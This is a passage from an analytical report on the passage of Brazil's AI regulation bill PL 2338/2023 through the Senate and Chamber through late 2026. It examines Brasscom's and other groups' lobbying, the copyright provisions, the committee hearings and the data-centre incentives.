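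The committee approved the text on 5 December in a symbolic vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. Brasil de Fato reported that the party groups had reached a deal. The full Senate agreed the same day to treat the bill as urgent, but senators wanted more time to read it, according to Congresso em Foco's *Senado deixa votação de projeto que regulamenta inteligência artificial para próxima semana* (2024).

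Randolfe had said he would reopen the free-expression changes in the full Senate. On 10 December, according to the official record of Pacheco's bill, the PT and Progressistas parties each requested a separate vote on an amendment. But the Senate changed only the wording of article 44, so the committee's deletions remained in place.

### Civil society's criticism

The strongest accusation came from Jonas Valente and Helena Martins, researchers who belong to the communication rights group Diracom. In an opinion article for Brasil de Fato, they blamed the failure to vote earlier in the year on lobbying by technology companies and CNI, and on resistance from the right and far right. They said technology companies were pressing senators and the government to reduce the bill's obligations. They added that senators and even members of the government were by then trying to widen its exceptions and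 close the list of high-risk uses.

Valente and Martins also reported that the federal government, which had quietly supported the bill, began to favour a weaker text once economic ministries joined the negotiations. They suggested that business might have influenced those ministries.

There is good evidence that industry weakened the bill. The November report made the preliminary assessment voluntary, and Valente and Martins found that it also removed most of the rules protecting workers, including measures against mass layoffs and a guarantee of human review for automated decisions affecting them. But the attempt to close the high-risk list failed. The evidence that industry blocked the bill is weaker, since Viana and the opposition had other reasons for delay and the Senate eventually passed it.

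In a separate Brasil de Fato news report, André Fernandes of Coalizão Direitos na Rede similarly complained that many obligations had become mere "good practices". The report names CNI, Google and Meta as sources of resistance.

Data Privacy Brasil, which backed the 28 November report despite the losses for workers, urged senators to resist three further industry demands: deleting the copyright chapter, exempting more stages of development from the law, and dropping the rule on recommendation systems. Industry clearly succeeded only in getting the recommendation systems rule dropped. The copyright chapter survived, and Gomes rejected an amendment to widen the law's exceptions, though he thought the existing exemption for research and development was already broad.

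None of these critics names Brasscom. Their criticism of "big tech" may well apply to some of its members, but Brasscom also represents Brazilian software and telecoms companies. The aims of Google or CNI are not evidence of Brasscom's actions.

### Whose pressure changed the text?

Nearly every change that helped industry had several possible sources. The table lists the senators whose amendments Gomes credited and the other groups known to have wanted similar changes.

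| Change | Senators credited | Others who wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary assessment made optional | Mara Gabrilli | Signatories of the May letter, who wanted lighter governance duties |
| Fewer impact assessment requirements | Pontes, Rogério, Oliveira, Izalci, Carlos Portinho, Mecias de Jesus | Signatories of the May letter |
| Scale of use dropped as a test of high risk | Izalci | No specific group identified |
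| Broader exemption for research and testing | Rogério, Oliveira | Industry, according to Data Privacy Brasil; government negotiators also sought wider exceptions, according to Valente and Martins |
| Most worker protections removed | None named | CNI, according to Valente and Martins |
| Recommendation systems removed from the high-risk list | Rogério, Mecias de Jesus, Izalci | ABES; platforms, according to Valente and Martins |
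| Separate liability rules dropped | None named | Signatories of the May letter; Brasscom in 2022 |

Even these links are uncertain, because an association can ask for a change that a senator already wanted. Rogério had his own objections to rules on online speech, and Gomes had his own reason to compromise because he needed votes from both the government and the opposition.

The clearest evidence of Brasscom's own influence would be a draft amendment that it gave to a senator and that later appeared in the bill word for word. If Brasscom answered the April consultation, comparing its submission with the June report could show which of its points Gomes took up. Testimony from Gomes's staff about why they changed a provision would also be useful. Meeting records would be weaker evidence because they would prove only access.

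Another test of Brasscom's influence is whether the Senate adopted anything that only Brasscom wanted. The advisory council was one of Brasscom's more distinctive ideas, and the Senate did not adopt it. The Senate did make the preliminary assessment optional, but this went further than Brasscom's 2022 proposal. Brasscom may have wanted more by 2024, or the concession may have owed more to someone else.

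## Copyright, public investment and the Chamber of Deputies

In December 2024 Brasscom joined other business groups in asking the Senate to drop the bill's copyright chapter. The Senate kept it, and the dispute moved to the Chamber, where Brasscom has argued that existing law should deal with copyright. Brasscom has also asked the state to spend more on AI and to cut taxes on AI infrastructure.

### What the Senate text requires

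Developers train generative AI on enormous collections of text, images and recordings, many of them under copyright. Articles 62 to 65 of the Senate text set out what they owe the owners. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on newspaper articles and sells access to it:

1. Under article 62, the company must publish a summary of the protected content it used. It may keep trade secrets out of the summary.
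2. Article 63 lets research and teaching institutions, museums, public archives and libraries use protected works without permission or payment. They need lawful access and a non-commercial purpose, and they may use only as much as the research requires. The chatbot company doesn't qualify, and neither would a research institute under its control.
3. Under article 64, a newspaper can forbid the company to use its articles. If the newspaper objects only after the training, the company may still owe damages.
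4. If the company does use the articles, article 65 requires it to pay. Newspapers can negotiate alone or as a group, and the price should reflect the company's size and how far the chatbot competes with the original articles.

The bill's text is somewhat unclear about copyright owners who never respond. Article 64 lets them prohibit the use of their works but doesn't require developers to ask first. The natural reading is that a developer that pays may train on a work until the owner objects.

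### The multi-sector statement

On 3 December 2024, the day the committee called off its vote, 22 associations addressed a joint statement to its members. Brasscom signed the statement and published it on its website. Ten of the signatories, including ABES and camara-e.net, represent technology or digital businesses. Nine represent farming and its suppliers, including seed producers, rubber growers and garlic producers. The American Chamber of Commerce also signed.

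Farm groups, including garlic growers, were unexpected allies in the dispute over training data. The signatories said Brazilian agriculture competes through efficiency and would suffer if fewer AI tools were available. The farm groups may also have been useful politically, since agriculture has one of the largest blocs in Congress.

The signatories mainly objected that the duties to pay and to disclose would make commercial training unviable in Brazil. They argued that developers would then train fewer models in Brazilian Portuguese, that tools for editing emails or searching long documents would get worse, and that Brazil would lose investment in data centres and in the renewable energy to run them. They contrasted the bill with the laws of Japan and Singapore, which broadly permit training, and of the European Union, where copyright owners can opt out by technical means.

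Industry groups asked senators to delete the copyright rules from the bill and debate them separately. Failing that, they wanted the law to declare that training AI on copyrighted works is legal and to let copyright owners opt out.

The statement contains no estimate of what the payments would cost, so its claim that they would make training unviable is hard to assess. A duty to pay makes training more expensive, but the increase would depend on prices that nobody had yet negotiated. The signatories also objected to disclosing the datasets themselves, while the text the Senate passed a week later requires only a summary. They may have been responding to an earlier draft.

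They had a better point about practicality. A large model may draw on works by millions of people, and finding and paying each of them could cost more than the works are worth to the developer. Collective bargaining would help, as it already does when radio stations pay for music, but many people who write web pages or take photographs have no organisation to bargain for them.

The effect on Brazilian companies also depends on where the rules apply, because a developer can train a model abroad and sell it in Brazil. If Brazil could charge only for training done in the country, local developers would bear most of the cost and creators would earn little. If it could charge for every model sold there, local developers would be at less of a disadvantage, but foreign suppliers might keep some products out of Brazil.

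### The creators' case

Creators had made their own requests in a letter to senators dated 8 April 2024, sent on behalf of groups from music, film and television, publishing, drama and journalism. Pro-Música Brasil (2024), the record industry's association, organised the letter with the president of the lawyers' institute IAB.

Their argument starts from the general copyright rule that anyone who wants to use a protected work needs a licence first. They argued that AI developers had ignored this rule on a massive scale and had built products that devalue the originals. They also feared that foreign technology companies would absorb Brazil's culture and give nothing back.

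The letter asks that developers get copyright owners' consent before using their works, pay them, and give them a way to track how the works are used. It allows no exception for commercial training. It also calls for strict liability for AI developers and would always place the burden of proof on them, which is nearly the opposite of what Brasscom wanted.

The Senate provided for payment to creators and kept commercial training out of the copyright exceptions. But a right to refuse is weaker than a requirement for prior consent, because copyright owners have to find out that their work is being used and then object. A summary of protected content may not be detailed enough for them to do so.

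The argument from fairness is reasonably strong where an AI product competes with the works used to train it. Someone who gets the news from a chatbot may stop visiting the newspaper's website. But the letter gives no figure for such losses, and experts disagree about whether training infringes copyright at all. *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Nóvoa and Mendonça, 2025), a study for Data Privacy Brasil, reports both views from the Chamber's hearings. Some experts argued that training is lawful if it doesn't use individual works.

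The creators also acknowledge in their letter that it is often hard to tell which works contributed to an AI system's output. This is a good reason to require disclosure, but it complicates payment because somebody has to decide how to divide the money. A collective fund could estimate each owner's share, but claiming from it would probably be easier for large record labels and publishers than for an independent illustrator.

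Much of the dispute is over what AI developers may do with a work when its copyright owner does nothing. The creators' proposal would bar developers from using it. The Senate text would apparently let them use it but require payment, while the opt-out that industry proposed would let them use it for free.

That default matters because many owners will never act. At the hearings, technology companies suggested that owners could opt out through robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which parts of a website to avoid. A newspaper can easily do this on its own site, but a photographer whose pictures appear on other people's sites can't, because only a site's operator controls the file.

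### Brasscom before the special committee

The Chamber set up a special committee on the bill in May 2025. Affonso Nina spoke on 10 June at its first hearing with outside guests. His slides, Brasscom's *Conceitos de IA e Modelos de Regulação* (2025), call for a "dynamic and light" model and warn against rigid rules that could soon become obsolete.

Brasscom wanted existing laws to cover as much as possible. In its slides, it left copyright, consumer protection, civil liability and crime to the laws that already govern them. Existing agencies would apply the AI law in their own sectors, following its general guidelines. Brasscom also cautioned that not everything automated is AI, since autonomous systems have existed for a long time.

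Brasscom asked deputies to examine the concept of risk more closely before classifying "hypothetical" uses, and to consider how likely the harms are. Considering probability is sensible, because a law based only on worst cases would treat almost any system as dangerous. But regulators rarely have good data on new uses, and companies hold much of the data that exists. If legislators waited for reliable probabilities, they might classify a use only after it had harmed people.

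The slides recommend looking beyond Europe to Japan, India and South Korea, which take different approaches to AI. Japan passed a law in May 2025 that promotes AI and relies on cooperation instead of fines, and India had no general AI law at the time. South Korea passed a law in December 2024 that puts special duties on "high-impact" AI and allows fines. The South Korean law is less strict than the Senate text but has a similar structure, so it only partly supports Brasscom's case.

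Brasscom also told deputies that the EU was already revising its legislation because the rules had held back technology. In November 2025, five months after the hearing, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The proposal supports Brasscom's advice to be cautious about copying the EU, though a delay is not evidence that the duties were wrong.

As in 2022, Brasscom wanted flexible rules and reliance on existing law and sector regulators. But the slides omit responsive regulation, companies classifying their own systems, and the advisory council, which were the more distinctive parts of the 2022 submission. They also don't mention the ANPD's coordinating role. Nina may have covered some of this aloud, and a short presentation has less room than a written submission. Still, Brasscom emphasized what the state should do to promote AI much more than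 how companies should regulate themselves.

Brasscom's request on copyright had also become simpler. In December 2024, Brasscom and its allies had given senators the option of a law that expressly permitted AI training. In its 2025 slides, Brasscom asks only to leave copyright to existing law. This would remove the new duty to pay, but it might not give developers much legal security. Brazil's 1998 copyright law generally requires prior authorisation and has no express exception for AI training, so the courts would have to decide whether training is lawful. Brasscom emphasises legal certainty, so an express permission would arguably suit it better.

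### The PBIA and data centres

The slides also propose strengthening the Brazilian AI Plan (PBIA), the government's public investment programme for 2024 to 2028. The government presented the plan in July 2024 with a budget of about 23 billion reais, more than half of it for business innovation. The rest is for computing infrastructure, training, AI in public services, and support for regulation and governance.

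Brasscom has welcomed the PBIA. The joint statement of December 2024 describes the plan as necessary and ambitious. The plan aims to promote Brazilian culture by training models in Brazil, and the signatories argued that the bill's copyright chapter would prevent this. In 2025 Brasscom went further and said the state was obliged to train workers, fund research, encourage infrastructure and open up public data. It also wanted tax incentives to attract investment in data centres, start-ups and research centres.

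These requests support Brasscom's case for lighter rules. They let it present itself as offering a plan for developing AI, when critics might otherwise see only opposition to regulation. They also suggest that strict rules would waste public money, because the state would be paying companies to invest while discouraging them from doing so.

The second argument holds only if the rules deter investment. Data centre owners must consider electricity, taxes, land and network connections, while most of the bill's duties fall on those who develop or use AI systems. The Senate text's exemption for data infrastructure reduces the burden further. Copyright is more relevant because a company might choose to train elsewhere, but data centres also do much work unrelated to training.

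Public investment can also go together with regulation, as in the PBIA itself. The incentives also have drawbacks. According to Rodrigues and colleagues, some participants at the hearings thought the environmental damage from data centres outweighed the benefits.

Congress has dealt with the incentives separately. In February 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, put Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro in charge of the bill for Redata, a special tax regime for data centres. Prado (2026) reported in *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs* that the regime was originally estimated to cost 7.2 billion reais in tax revenue between 2026 and 2028. That is nearly a third of the PBIA's budget. Ribeiro, who is also the AI bill's rapporteur, asked in June 2026 for the data-centre incentives to be given priority but ruled out adding them to the AI bill, according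 to Sobreira (2026) in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*. Companies could therefore get the tax breaks whatever the Chamber decides about AI regulation.

### Who spoke at the hearings

The special committee held 12 hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025. Rodrigues and colleagues classified the guests at 11 of them by sector, leaving out the first, at which deputies discussed only their work plan. They found that 33.1% of the guests represented the private sector, 27.7% government, 21.6% civil society, and 15% the technical and scientific community.

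These figures add up to 97.4%, and the last one is probably a mistake. The technical community's average, calculated from the study's results for the individual hearings, is 17.6%, which would bring the total to 100%. The figures are averages of the 11 hearings, not shares of all the speakers, so a hearing with few guests counts as much as one with many.

The mix of guests differed widely from these averages on some subjects. Companies and their associations supplied two-thirds of the guests at the hearing on national competitiveness, but an eighth at the first hearing on public services and critical infrastructure. Civil society had 80% of the guests at the second copyright hearing and none at four others, including both hearings on infrastructure, incentives and regulatory sandboxes. Brasscom's proposals for public investment may therefore have met less opposition than industry's views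 on copyright. At the hearing where Nina spoke, the private sector and civil society each had a third of the guests.

The researchers watched the hearings and later checked their notes against official records. But they counted each guest under one sector, even if the guest had ties to several, and didn't examine whether groups that presented themselves as civil society were independent of companies. They also left out the regional and international seminars that began in October 2025. The committee's chair, Luísa Canziani, said the regional seminars would look at successful uses of AI, so those seminars may have given companies another chance to make a good impression.

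Even a perfect count wouldn't measure influence, because one persuasive speaker can matter more than five others and private meetings don't appear in the figures. The private sector also doesn't have a single view, and the study doesn't name the people behind particular arguments, so it can't show which ideas came from Brasscom. For example, business speakers proposed that the law presume compliance by companies that follow international standards. That would suit Brasscom, which wanted to rely on such standards in 2022, but other associations could easily have suggested it.

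### The bill in 2026

Ribeiro's report was still unfinished in June 2026. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reports that on 9 June Motta ruled out a vote that week. He mentioned the missing report, other business blocking the Chamber's agenda, and the need to talk to the Senate, which has the last word on amendments.

The vote then slipped until after the October elections, as Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported in July. Startupi said the delay left companies in a regulatory vacuum while they had to follow strict rules from the electoral court. On 3 August, Congress's advisory council on communication was still waiting for the special committee's report, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026). By 1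 October the bill had 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

In Lisbon in June, Ribeiro argued for a "living law", according to PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026). He presumably meant a law that can adapt as the technology changes, which sounds much like Brasscom's "dynamic" model. But such a law could also give regulators wide powers to add duties later, which Brasscom would probably not welcome.

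Ribeiro's critics expect him to favour industry. Prado reported in November that Ribeiro had defended more flexible rules for AI and had visited Google, Meta and Microsoft on a publicly funded trip. Humberto Ribeiro, a director of the campaign group Sleeping Giants Brasil, accused the rapporteur of trying to hollow out AI regulation while securing tax breaks for big technology companies. The trip and the work on Redata make the suspicion understandable, but they don't show what he will write. A rapporteur also has ordinary reasons to visit the companies a law would regulate.

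He also faces pressure from the other side on copyright. In September, Margareth Menezes, who became culture minister in 2023, and Marcos Alves de Souza, a copyright official in the ministry, argued for payment. *Direito autoral é insumo para a IA generativa e deve ser remunerado* (Menezes and Souza, 2026) treats copyright as an input to generative AI, like any other that a company has to buy. Sérgio Branco of ITS Rio was more cautious at the August debate. He considered transparency about training data essential but warned against requirements that would discourage companies from developing models in Brazil.

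News coverage up to early December 2026 contains no report of a Chamber vote on PL 2338/2023 or of a substitute text from Ribeiro. On 3 December, the Chamber passed a separate bill setting competition rules for digital markets by 311 votes to 160 (Portal AZ, *Câmara aprova regulação da concorrência digital; TJPI inaugura Fórum*, 2026). That bill now goes to the Senate. Its passage doesn't change the AI bill's status, but it means the elections no longer explain the delay.

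The current Congress ends on 31 January 2027. The Chamber normally archives unfinished bills at that point, but its rules exempt those that come from the Senate, so the AI bill should survive. Newly elected deputies would then inherit it and may want further changes.

Brasscom's June 2025 presentation appears to contain its latest detailed public position on the bill. Brasscom can't say which of Ribeiro's provisions it would accept until he publishes a text.
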